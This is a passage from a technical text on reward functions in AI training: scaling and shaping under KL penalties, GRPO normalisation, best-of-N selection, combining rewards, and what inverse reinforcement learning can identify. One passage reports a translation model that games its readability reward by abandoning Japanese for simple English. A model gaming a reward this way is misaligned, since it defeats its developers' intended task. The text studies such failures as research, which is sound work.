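where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). If we substitute this for the reward, the reference model cancels and the objective becomes

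β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Training can't affect the first term, and the second is largest when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reference model gives every response the same probability, this is the soft-optimal rule for a single choice.

Adding a number f(x) that depends only on the prompt multiplies every term exp(r/β), and therefore Z(x), by the same factor, so the shift cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by such a shift, and show that such rewards imply the same preferences between responses and the same optimum.

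Scaling the reward changes the optimal model because the reward and β appear only as the ratio r/β. Tripling the reward has the same effect as dividing β by three. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β = 1. The optimal model is then correct 23 per cent of the time. If the reward for a correct answer is 3 instead, it is correct 69 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, the optimal model would always be correct under either reward. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

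The scale can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt-dependent scales to study sharpening. In sharpening, training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but reduces the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. A common measure of this range is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

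Matrenok and colleagues proved that a developer can maximise pass@k, minus the usual penalty, by ordinary training with a different reward for each prompt. Instead of 1, a correct answer earns

k(1 − p*)^(k−1),

where p* is the success rate of the optimal model on that prompt. This is the rate at which pass@k rises with p. For k = 4, a correct answer earns 2.9 on a prompt where p* is 0.1 but only 0.004 on one where it is 0.9. Dividing β by the same number for each prompt has the same effect.

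The team trained two models on competition mathematics and tested them on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Ordinary training usually improved the models more when they had one attempt per problem, but its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. Models trained for k = 2 or 4 did better with many attempts.

These results may be due more to the overall scale of the reward than to the differences between prompts. In the main mathematics experiments, β was at most 0.001. With such a weak penalty, p* is close to 1 for every prompt that the reference model sometimes solves, so the adjusted reward is small for all of them. For β = 0.0005 and k = 2, the team's equations give a reward of 0.0045 if the reference model solves the problem 5 per cent of the time and 0.0032 if it solves it half the time. The reward for the harder problem is 1.4 times as large, but both are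 less than 1/200 of the usual reward of 1.

That is equivalent to keeping the reward at 1 and raising β above 0.1. Even if it were the same for every prompt, a penalty this strong would keep the model close to the reference model and so reduce sharpening. To isolate the effect of the differences between prompts, the team would have had to compare its method with ordinary training at a similarly high β.

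### Normalising rewards within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular way to train reasoning models, adjusts the scale of the reward automatically. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. Each response then gets an advantage,

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

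If every reward r in the group becomes ar + b, with a > 0, subtracting the group mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a, even if a and b differ from prompt to prompt. This normalisation also cancels the reward adjustment used by Matrenok and colleagues, who point out that with GRPO the multiplier has to be applied after the normalisation.

The table shows one prompt with three responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives each the same probability, and β = 1 in the penalised objective.

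| Scores of A, B and C | Optimal probabilities with the penalty (%) | Advantages in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0, 24.5, 66.5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 5, 6, 7 (5 added) | 9.0, 24.5, 66.5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 3, 6 (tripled) | 0.2, 4.7, 95.0 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 4 (squared) | 1.7, 4.7, 93.6 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |

Normalising removes the shift and the change of scale but not the effect of squaring. In the last row, B still scores 1, but its advantage falls from 0 to −0.39 because C's higher score raises the mean.

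An unreliable grader can cause the same kind of change. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same grader score fixed groups of responses twice. Differences in individual scores shifted the advantages across whole groups, and the two scorings could push the model in opposing directions.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the effect for answers marked either right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the gradient of p by this standard deviation gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average success rate. Raising p from 0 to 10 per cent, or from 90 to 100 per cent, then counts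 about three times as much as raising it from 45 to 55 per cent. Subtracting the mean has no such effect on the objective.

On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by the standard deviation raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whatever the scale of the reward. They estimate that this happens for 44 per cent of groups of eight answers.

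Whether the division helps in practice is less clear. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) explains it as adapting the size of each training step to the prompt. In Ge's experiments, the division improved a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically distinguishable difference to one with 7 billion.

If training also includes a penalty for leaving the reference model, normalising the rewards makes the effect of the penalty's weight, β, more consistent. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) compares how far the optimal model moves from its starting point with and without normalised rewards. For right-or-wrong answers with success rate p and a large β, the divergence is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) with the original rewards and 1/(2β²) with normalised ones, which doesn't depend on p. With normalisation, multiplying the original reward by a constant also no longer changes the balance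 with the penalty, although changing β still does.

This holds only if the developer normalises the reward before subtracting the penalty. If they subtract the penalty first, doubling the reward doubles only part of what GRPO normalises, so the factor of two doesn't cancel. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that putting the penalty inside the reward also distorts the objective, because GRPO's implicit objective isn't linear in the reward.

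### Choosing the best of several responses

A developer can also use a reward without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. If the candidates are A, B and C from the table, this method selects C in all four rows, including the one with squared scores.

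Best-of-N selects the same response after any strictly increasing change to the scores, even if the change is different for every prompt. This allows many more changes than positive scaling and shifts, because best-of-N never averages scores or weighs them against a penalty.

In best-of-N sampling, the number of candidates, N, controls how strongly the reward affects the output, as the reward's scale does in penalised training. If 10 per cent of a model's responses are correct and the reward model always scores correct ones higher, choosing the best of eight gives a correct response 57 per cent of the time, regardless of the gap between the scores. But a larger N also raises the chance of selecting a rare bad response that the reward model overrates.

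*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) concludes that squared error is a poor way to judge a reward model for best-of-N, because doubling the model's scores changes the squared error without changing which responses are selected. The paper instead measures how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two typical responses is better. It proves that if this error is small and N is well chosen, best-of-N does as well as any method can at producing responses that beat those of the reference model.

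The paper also acknowledges that the measure ignores how much better one response is than another, so a low error doesn't guarantee a high expected true reward. A reward model could make only a few mistakes, but make them where the responses differ most in true reward.

### Adding rewards with different scales

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant can change the behaviour of a soft-optimal agent, because the agent maximises the sum of its return and the randomness of its policy, and the constant multiplies only the return. Scale also matters when two reward functions are added, even for an exact optimiser, because multiplying one of them changes its weight relative to the other.

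Suppose option A scores 3 on one reward and 0 on another, while option B scores 0 and 2. The totals are 3 and 2, so A is better. If we double only the second reward, the totals become 3 and 4 and B is better, even though the ranking of the options under each separate reward hasn't changed.

Doubling both rewards would have been harmless. Of the changes considered here, only positive scaling has to be the same for every part of a sum. Each reward can be shaped with its own potential, provided that both use the same discount factor, because the added terms combine into shaping with the sum of the two potentials. S'-redistribution can also be applied to each reward separately, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Constant shifts to the separate rewards add up to one constant shift, which is harmless if all episodes have the same length.

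*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when GRPO normalises only the sum of the rewards, a reward that varies much less than the others can have little effect on training. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the resulting advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98 respectively.

The team trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, answering instead in simple English that scored 0.99 for readability. When a separate language model compared this model's translations with those from before training, it preferred the newer ones only 36 per cent of the time.

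To remedy this, Ichihara and colleagues normalise each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, then makes no difference. With this change, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69 per cent of the time. The judge also rated the method highest in the team's four other translation tests.

But giving every reward the same standard deviation also sets how much each one counts, and these weights depend on which responses are in the group. Consider the options (3, 0) and (0, 2) again, with a third response in the group. If the third response scores (9, 0), the first reward varies more than the second and gets less weight, so (0, 2) ranks above (3, 0). If the third response scores (0, 10), the order is reversed, even though the two options and the two rewards are the same.

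Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately, but for a different reason. In their example, each of two responses can earn one point for each of two goals. GRPO computes the same two advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. This is because doubling the first pair gives the second, adding 1 to the first pair gives the third, and neither change affects GRPO's advantages. Liu and colleagues describe treating these cases alike as a loss of information, since meeting both goals should count for more than meeting one. With separate normalisation, if one response meets neither goal, the other gets twice the advantage for meeting both goals as it would for meeting one.

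The method then divides the combined advantages by one standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts, which preserves their relative sizes. In the team's tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, it consistently outperformed GRPO. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead uses the correlations between the rewards when it normalises. In this method, multiplying all the rewards by the same number multiplies every advantage by that number, so the common scale can still affect the balance between the rewards and a penalty.

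Even when rewards are on a common scale, their weights don't always have the intended effect during training. Liu and colleagues found that if one goal is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. Counting the easy goal only if the response reached a set score on the hard one worked better. The total reward is then no longer a weighted sum, so this method changes which behaviour is best as well as how the model learns.

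Adding or averaging inferred rewards raises the same difficulty. Suppose an analyst observes two people, infers a reward function for each and wants a policy that serves both. If the people act optimally, one person's reward multiplied by 100 would explain that person's behaviour equally well, but it would dominate the average. Utility theory doesn't determine the relative scale of the two rewards, because the unit of each person's utility function is arbitrary.

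Averaging several reward models for the same task carries a similar risk if their scales differ, because the model with the largest scale has the most influence, whether or not it is the most accurate. If the models differ only by shifts that depend on the prompt, the average differs from each of them by another such shift, which cancels in penalised training.

An analyst can put inferred rewards on a common scale by giving them all the same range, or the same standard deviation over a fixed set of responses, but different conventions can lead to different choices. If the rewards describe separate goals of one person, that person's choices between options that trade one goal off against another are better evidence of how to scale them. Someone who picks an option with rewards (3, 0) over one with rewards (0, 2) values three units of the first reward more than two units of the second, and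 further choices of this kind can narrow down the relative weight of the two rewards.

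## What demonstrations and comparisons can reveal about scale, shift and shaping

Tripling the reward of a soft-optimal robot makes it stay in the hall less often, so its behaviour reveals something about the scale of its reward. An exactly optimal robot's behaviour doesn't, because tripling the reward leaves the same behaviour optimal. Skalse and colleagues worked out what an observer still can't determine about the reward from unlimited data of different kinds. The table covers a single environment whose dynamics and discount factor the observer knows. In the noisy comparisons, a person's choices follow the formula of Christiano and colleagues, so mistakes become rarer as the gap in return between the two options grows.

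| Data | Changes to the reward that stay open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state |
| A soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy, temperature known | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| The same, temperature unknown | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
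| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of events | Positive scaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole courses of events | At least positive scaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling; at most any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |

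Comparisons and lotteries also don't determine the reward for any step that can't happen. If they involve only complete trajectories, they don't determine the reward for any step the agent can never reach either.

### Demonstrations

An optimal demonstrator shows which actions are best, but not by how much. If it sometimes uses every optimal action, any action it never takes must be worse. This rules out the zero reward, under which all actions are equally good. But a demonstrator with two equally good actions may always take the same one. An observer who allows for this can conclude only that no other action is better, and the zero reward meets that condition. Ng and Russell (2000) therefore had to deal with the zero reward as one of the solutions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the feasible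 set for an optimal expert as all rewards that fit its behaviour, and this set also includes the zero reward.

Demonstrations also leave out states the demonstrator never visits. Suppose the robot always starts in the kitchen and stays there, earning 2 per step. Staying in the hall could earn 100 per step, and the demonstrations wouldn't reveal it. But the hall would then be worth 200, so the reward for leaving the kitchen would have to be less than −96 for the robot to stay in the kitchen.

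A soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour shows how much better one action is than another, measured in units of the temperature. Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves that behaviour unchanged. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) therefore set the temperature to 1 in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, which fixes the units of reward.

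One reward compatible with the agent's behaviour can be computed directly from its policy π, as the logarithm of the probability with which it takes each action. If R(s, a) = log π(a|s), then V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation, because the sum of exp(log π(a|s)) over actions is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The Q-values are then log π(a|s), and the soft-optimal policy is π itself.

The table shows this log-policy reward for a soft-optimal robot with the kitchen reward and a temperature of 1.

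| Step | Kitchen reward | Probability (%) | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 44.4 | −0.81 |
| Hall to kitchen | −1 | 55.6 | −0.59 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 2 | 96.2 | −0.04 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 3.8 | −3.27 |

The log-policy reward looks very different from the kitchen reward, but it gives the four deterministic policies expected returns of −0.35, −0.85, −2.85 and −3.85. Each is 2.85 lower than under the kitchen reward, so the differences between policies are the same under both. An analyst who has only the robot's action frequencies can therefore compute how much better one policy is than another. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the analyst can also predict how the agent would behave if some of its actions became unavailable. Neither result generally holds under different dynamics or a different discount factor.

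### Why mistakes are informative

Comparisons can distinguish rewards that demonstrations can't. Suppose a person compares two courses of events in the flat. In the first, the robot starts in the kitchen and stays there. In the second, it starts in the hall, walks to the kitchen and stays. The first has a return of 4 under the kitchen reward and 0 under the doorway reward, while the second has a return of 1 under both. By the formula for noisy comparisons, the person prefers the first 95 per cent of the time under the kitchen reward and 27 per cent under the doorway reward. Potential shaping lowers each return by the potential of the starting state. This doesn't affect the robot's choices, because it can't choose where it starts, but it can affect a person's comparison of courses of events that start in different rooms.

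Comparisons also rule out S'-redistribution among steps that can happen, because the person judges the outcome that occurred. If a demonstrator reaches the left and right rooms with equal chance, it acts the same way whether the left room earns 4 and the right room 0 or the reverse, but a person who compares the two outcomes says which is better.

Comparisons between fragments of any length reveal even more, because a single step can be compared with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the step earns R, the person prefers it with probability exp(R)/(exp(R) + 1), which determines R exactly. It is hard to see how one would ask a real person to make this comparison.

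These results depend on the person making mistakes, as an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal chance. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth ½ on average and the agent should take it, but if the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −½ and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a person who never makes mistakes prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their answers don't show which prize is the true one.

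A person who makes mistakes according to the formula wrongly prefers playing safe to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 when it is 9. Unlimited data would reveal this difference, but a real data set probably wouldn't. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the person would prefer winning 75 per cent of the time with the larger prize and 71 per cent with the smaller, a difference that is much easier to detect.

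The problem can arise even without chance. Suppose an agent can finish a task in two steps with a reward of −1 each or in one step with a reward of −3. A person who compares single steps without error always prefers a step with reward −1 to the step with reward −3. They would give the same answers if each step in the two-step route had a reward of −2, but the one-step route would then be better.

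Inferring the size of a reward gap from how often a person makes mistakes requires knowing how the two are related. Suppose a person chooses winning over playing safe 99 per cent of the time, and playing safe over losing 75 per cent of the time. Under the logistic formula, the two gaps are 4.6 and 1.1, a ratio of 4.2. If the person's errors instead follow a normal distribution, as in another common model of choice, the ratio is only 3.4. A gamble that wins one time in five and otherwise loses is worth taking only if the first gap is at least four times the second. So, given the same choices, the agent should take the gamble if the first model is right and play safe if the second is right.

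If people gave a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time regardless of the gap, we could not infer its size from their mistakes. Skalse and colleagues therefore warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. A more reliable way to learn about the gamble is to ask the person to choose between it and the safe option. Choices between such lotteries determine the ratios of gaps without a model of mistakes, leaving only the overall scale undetermined.

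### Clips of equal length

People usually compare clips of the same length, which can't reveal a constant shift even if people make mistakes. In the maze, where each step earns −1, comparisons of ordinary steps fit a reward of +1 per step equally well, and an agent trained on that reward would avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues report that the standard method failed catastrophically with both human and simulated answers in grid worlds with episodes of varying length, unless they corrected for this.

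A constant shift becomes detectable if clips can continue past the end of the episode. For example, one clip might show the agent wandering for three steps, and another might show it reaching the goal on the first step, followed by two empty steps after the episode ends. If the reward is −1 for each step in the episode and 0 for each empty step, the totals are −3 and −1, so the second clip is preferred. Adding 2 to the reward for each step in the episode changes the totals to 3 and 1, so the first clip is preferred. The preference reverses because the analyst has fixed the reward for empty steps at zero.

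Comparisons of single steps also contain no information about the discount factor, because there are no later rewards to discount. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of language models face this problem when people compare individual responses.

### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues doubt the standard model, which assumes that people add up the rewards they see in a clip. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before it hits, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clips, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

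They propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. They define a clip's regret as

the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps,

where V* and Q* are the optimal value and Q-function. Each term is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so it is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The chance of preferring clip 1 is then

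1 / (1 + exp(regret of clip 1 − regret of clip 2)).

If each step gives a reward of −1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to return.

With this model, unlimited comparisons determine the optimal policies even if people make no mistakes. People rank clips with zero regret highest, and these clips contain only optimal actions. Since the data include every possible clip, the top-ranked ones show every optimal action in every state. A constant shift that changed which actions were optimal would also change the ranking of clips, so the comparisons would reveal it.

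This result concerns only the optimal policies. If people also make mistakes according to the formula, their answers determine every optimal advantage. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping or S'-redistribution still lead to the same distribution of answers, just as they lead to the same behaviour in a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, with small penalties for each road surface. The regret model predicted people's answers better and led to better policies. But the team had trained them on the task, and moves had no random effects, so good moves were fairly easy to recognise.

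The model is less plausible for tasks that people don't understand well, because it assumes that they can recognise optimal behaviour. Someone who can recognise a good backflip may not know which movement in mid-air leads to a good landing. The model also assumes that people judge a decision rather than its lucky or unlucky outcome, so they would consider a lottery ticket a bad purchase even if it won. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

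### Mistaking advantage for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider an algorithm that assumes people judge by adding up rewards when they actually judge by regret. They conclude that the algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function and treats it as a reward.

With an exact advantage function, this mistake is harmless in the original environment, because the advantages are the true reward after potential shaping with V*, averaged over next states. The discount factor doesn't matter either, because the best available reward in every state is zero, which makes the optimal value of every state zero.

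In practice, the algorithm learns the advantages only up to a constant, and the constant matters when episodes can end at different times. An undiscounted agent never finishes if the learned rewards around some loop have a positive total, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Extending the clips with steps after the end of the episode brought the best score in each state closer to zero but didn't remove the problem.

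Knox and colleagues use the same idea to explain why training language models on human comparisons works. Chatbot developers usually train the model to maximise the score of its next response and ignore the later turns of the conversation. This would be short-sighted if the score were a reward, but an advantage already includes the response's effect on later turns.

Their explanation doesn't change the algorithm, so the success of these language models doesn't favour it over the standard account. The experiments don't settle the matter either, because the regret model itself generated the preferences used in them. Treating advantages as rewards is also risky in a new environment. If the robot were rewarded with the advantages computed from the kitchen reward, it would keep trying a locked kitchen door, as it does with the doorway reward.

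### What a normalisation does

Economists usually select one reward from the many that fit by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, for example, Kang describes replacing the engine as the anchor. Suppose that the anchor action a₀ earns 0 and the temperature is 1. A soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so for the anchor action

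V(s) = γE[V(S')] − log π(a₀|s),

where S' is the next state after taking a₀. There is one such equation for each state, and together they determine V. The analyst then computes Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every other action and subtracts γE[V(S')] to get its reward.

The table applies this method to the soft-optimal robot's action frequencies, using two anchors. The last row gives the probability that the robot would try to enter the kitchen if someone locked the door.

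| | Choosing the hall earns 0 | Choosing the kitchen earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | −½ |
| Hall to kitchen | −1 | 0 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −3½ |
| Tries the locked door | 27% | 62% |

The first anchor recovers the kitchen reward exactly, because choosing the hall earns 0 in both rooms. The second anchor is false and gives the optimal advantages instead. Both rewards predict the same behaviour while the door is unlocked, so no amount of data from the original flat could show which anchor is right.

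A normalisation therefore chooses one reward from an equivalence class by convention and reveals nothing new about the agent. Kang defends normalisation on similar grounds, noting that it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Any normalisation gives the same answer as long as the analyst asks only about differences between policies in the same environment. But the predictions for the locked door depend on the anchor, so the analyst needs a reason to believe that the anchor is true.

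Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general normalisation that fixes the average reward in each state under a reference policy. The average can be set to zero for convenience. It can also be taken from measured rewards in another data set, which adds information.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead use least squares to choose one of the compatible rewards. They state that this doesn't remove the ambiguity. Their error bounds therefore apply to the distance between an estimate and the chosen reward, which may itself be far from the agent's true reward.

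More demonstrations don't help either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, if error in each direction counts according to how sharply the fit worsens in that direction. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover directions in which the fit doesn't worsen at all.

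Behaviour can contradict the assumption that reward depends only on the current state, so the assumption is not a normalisation. If the robot's reward depended only on which room it was in, it would choose the kitchen equally often from both rooms, because the choice has the same consequences in each. It chooses the kitchen 56 per cent of the time from the hall and 96 per cent of the time from the kitchen, so no reward that depends only on the room fits its behaviour.

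Adversarial IRL, which resembles GAIL, tries to learn a reward and a potential separately. Kang finds that it can separate them only if the reward depends on the state alone and the dynamics are deterministic. The possible moves must also connect the states well enough, the demonstrations must cover them, and training must reach an exact solution.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

Data from another environment can replace the anchor. Suppose the reward depends only on the room and the robot's choice, and an observer watches the robot in the original flat and again with the kitchen door locked. When the door is locked, trying it and staying both leave the robot in the hall, so only their immediate rewards matter. If the robot tries the door 27 per cent of the time, trying must earn 1 less than staying. That difference matches the first anchor in the table and rules out the second.

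The two sets of observations together determine the reward except for a constant shift. Observing the robot in more environments wouldn't reveal the shift if every episode went on forever. The observer would need an environment in which the robot could end the episode, for example by switching itself off. If the temperature is unknown but the same everywhere, the scale is also undetermined.

The second environment has to test something the first didn't settle. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other can't. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, so observing the agent in several environments is more promising than collecting different kinds of data in the same one. The locked door would be much less useful if the reward also depended on the next state,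 because a failed attempt would then be a new kind of step with its own reward, so it would show nothing about the reward for a successful one.

### Averaging the candidates

An agent in a new environment still has to act when no further data are available. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three approaches in earlier work. The first is to pick any reward that fits the data, with no guarantee that it is right. The second is to plan for the worst reward that fits, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The third is to minimise a weighted average of the loss over all rewards that fit.

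A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The agent can therefore maximise this average by planning with a single reward, the centroid of the feasible set.

The set is unbounded, so the average over it depends on where one cuts it off. A common choice lets every reward range between −1 and 1 with equal weight. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before anyone has observed the expert's behaviour. They instead limit the optimal values and advantages, which gives all deterministic policies equal weight when the expert is optimal.

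Any reward R(s, a) equals V*(s) − γE[V*(S')] plus the optimal advantage of the action. Positive and negative values of V* are equally likely within the limits, so the V* terms average to zero and the centroid is the average advantage. For an optimal expert, the demonstrated action has zero advantage and the other actions' advantages all average to the same negative number. In the states the expert visited, the centroid therefore gives 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to every other action after rescaling. For a soft-optimal expert, the advantages are known exactly, and the centroid is the log-policy reward.

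Lazzati and Metelli tried their method in a grid where each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The resulting policies largely repeated the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. That is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if it was trying to reach a particular place. In the flat, the centroid for an optimal expert gives a reward of 1 for choosing the kitchen, so a robot that plans with it would try the locked door forever.

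## Why heatmaps, numerical error and correlations mislead

Researchers usually test a method for inferring rewards on a task whose true reward they know, so they can compare the inferred reward with the true one. They may look at the two reward functions side by side, or calculate the error or correlation between them. A reward that leads to the wrong behaviour can do better on any of these checks than one that is equivalent to the true reward.

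### Comparing rewards by eye

Gleave and colleagues drew heatmaps of four reward functions for a three-by-three grid, in which the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring square. In each square, the colour of a central circle shows the reward for staying, and the colour of a triangle shows the reward for moving to the neighbour on that side. Each function has 33 rewards, few enough to fit in one picture.

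Two of the rewards, Sparse and Dense, rank all policies the same way under any dynamics, because Dense is Sparse after positive scaling and potential shaping. They look quite different in the heatmap because it shows what shaping adds to each step, and readers can't see from it that these amounts cancel along a trajectory.

The other two rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. This policy takes the agent along the middle row, which under Cliff is beside squares where it would get −4. If moves can slip, the agent may do better to walk along the top row, where it gets a penalty of 1. Considering only these two penalties, the top row is better once the chance of falling off the cliff exceeds a quarter, and Path and Cliff then have different optimal policies. The heatmaps don't show how often moves slip, so readers can't use them to determine whether the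 difference between these two rewards matters.

Reading a reward function as a list of numbers is not much easier. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning on a small grid world with food and water. The agent's task was to spend as little time hungry as possible, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The participants watched clips of 12 trajectories, ranked from best to worst, then chose which of two reward functions suited the task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers had deliberately included rewards with different scales and ranges, so the pairs were harder than random ones, but each reward function depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

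### Comparing rewards by number

Suppose an agent moves between two states, always reaches the state it chooses, and discounts future reward by γ = ½. The table gives the true reward R and two candidates, X and Y.

| | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from 1 to 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Go from 2 to 1 | 0 | −6 | 0.5 |
| Stay in state 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Euclidean distance from R | 0 | 7.35 | 0.64 |
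| Correlation with R | 1 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation with R | 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Under R, the agent should go to state 2 and stay there, which gives a return of 2 from either state. X adds potential shaping to R, with a potential of 0 in state 1 and 6 in state 2, so it ranks all policies as R does.

Y has a different optimal policy. Under Y, staying in state 2 forever has a return of 0.6/(1 − ½) = 1.2, while repeatedly leaving and coming back has a return of 0.5 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0.5 + … = 1.33. An agent trained on Y therefore leaves state 2 every time it gets there. Its true return is 1.33 if it starts in state 1 and 0.67 if it starts in state 2. The average is 1, half the best possible average.

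Y scores better on all three measures in the table. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so it counts every change to an entry as an error. Even 10R, which is the true reward in other units, is 12.7 away from R by this measure.

Correlation ignores positive scaling. It also ignores constant shifts, even when they matter because the agent can end episodes early. But it counts potential shaping as disagreement, and X differs from R only by potential shaping. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries, does worse still. Like R, Y gives both steps into state 2 a higher reward than either step into state 1, but this ordering doesn't determine whether the agent should stay in state 2.

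Correlation does at least distinguish a reward from its negative. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only 0.03, but their correlation is −1.

### When a small error is safe

A numerical error is safe if it is small on every step and the agent's choices aren't close. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ by at most ε on any step. Over a course of events that never ends, the two returns then differ by at most

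ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The optimal Q-value of each action can also change by at most ε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the best action's value falls by this much and another action's value rises by the same amount, so the best action stays best if it leads by more than 2ε/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the lead has to be more than 2. Suppose the agent must choose permanently between a room with a reward of 1 per step and another with a reward of 0.981. Their discounted returns are 100 and 98.1, so the lead is only 1.9. If the learned reward is 0.01 too low in the better room and 0.01 too high in the other, the agent sees rewards of 0.99 and 0.991 and chooses the worse room.

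The same quantity limits how much true return the agent can lose. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with the truly best policy, because each policy's return under the learned reward differs from its true return by at most ε/(1 − γ). In the example, the agent loses 1.9 out of 100.

In the two-state world, the optimal action is better by 1 in both states, so no error below ¼ can change the optimal policy. Y is wrong by up to ½, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. X is wrong by up to 6 but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a large error alone doesn't show that the optimal policy has changed.

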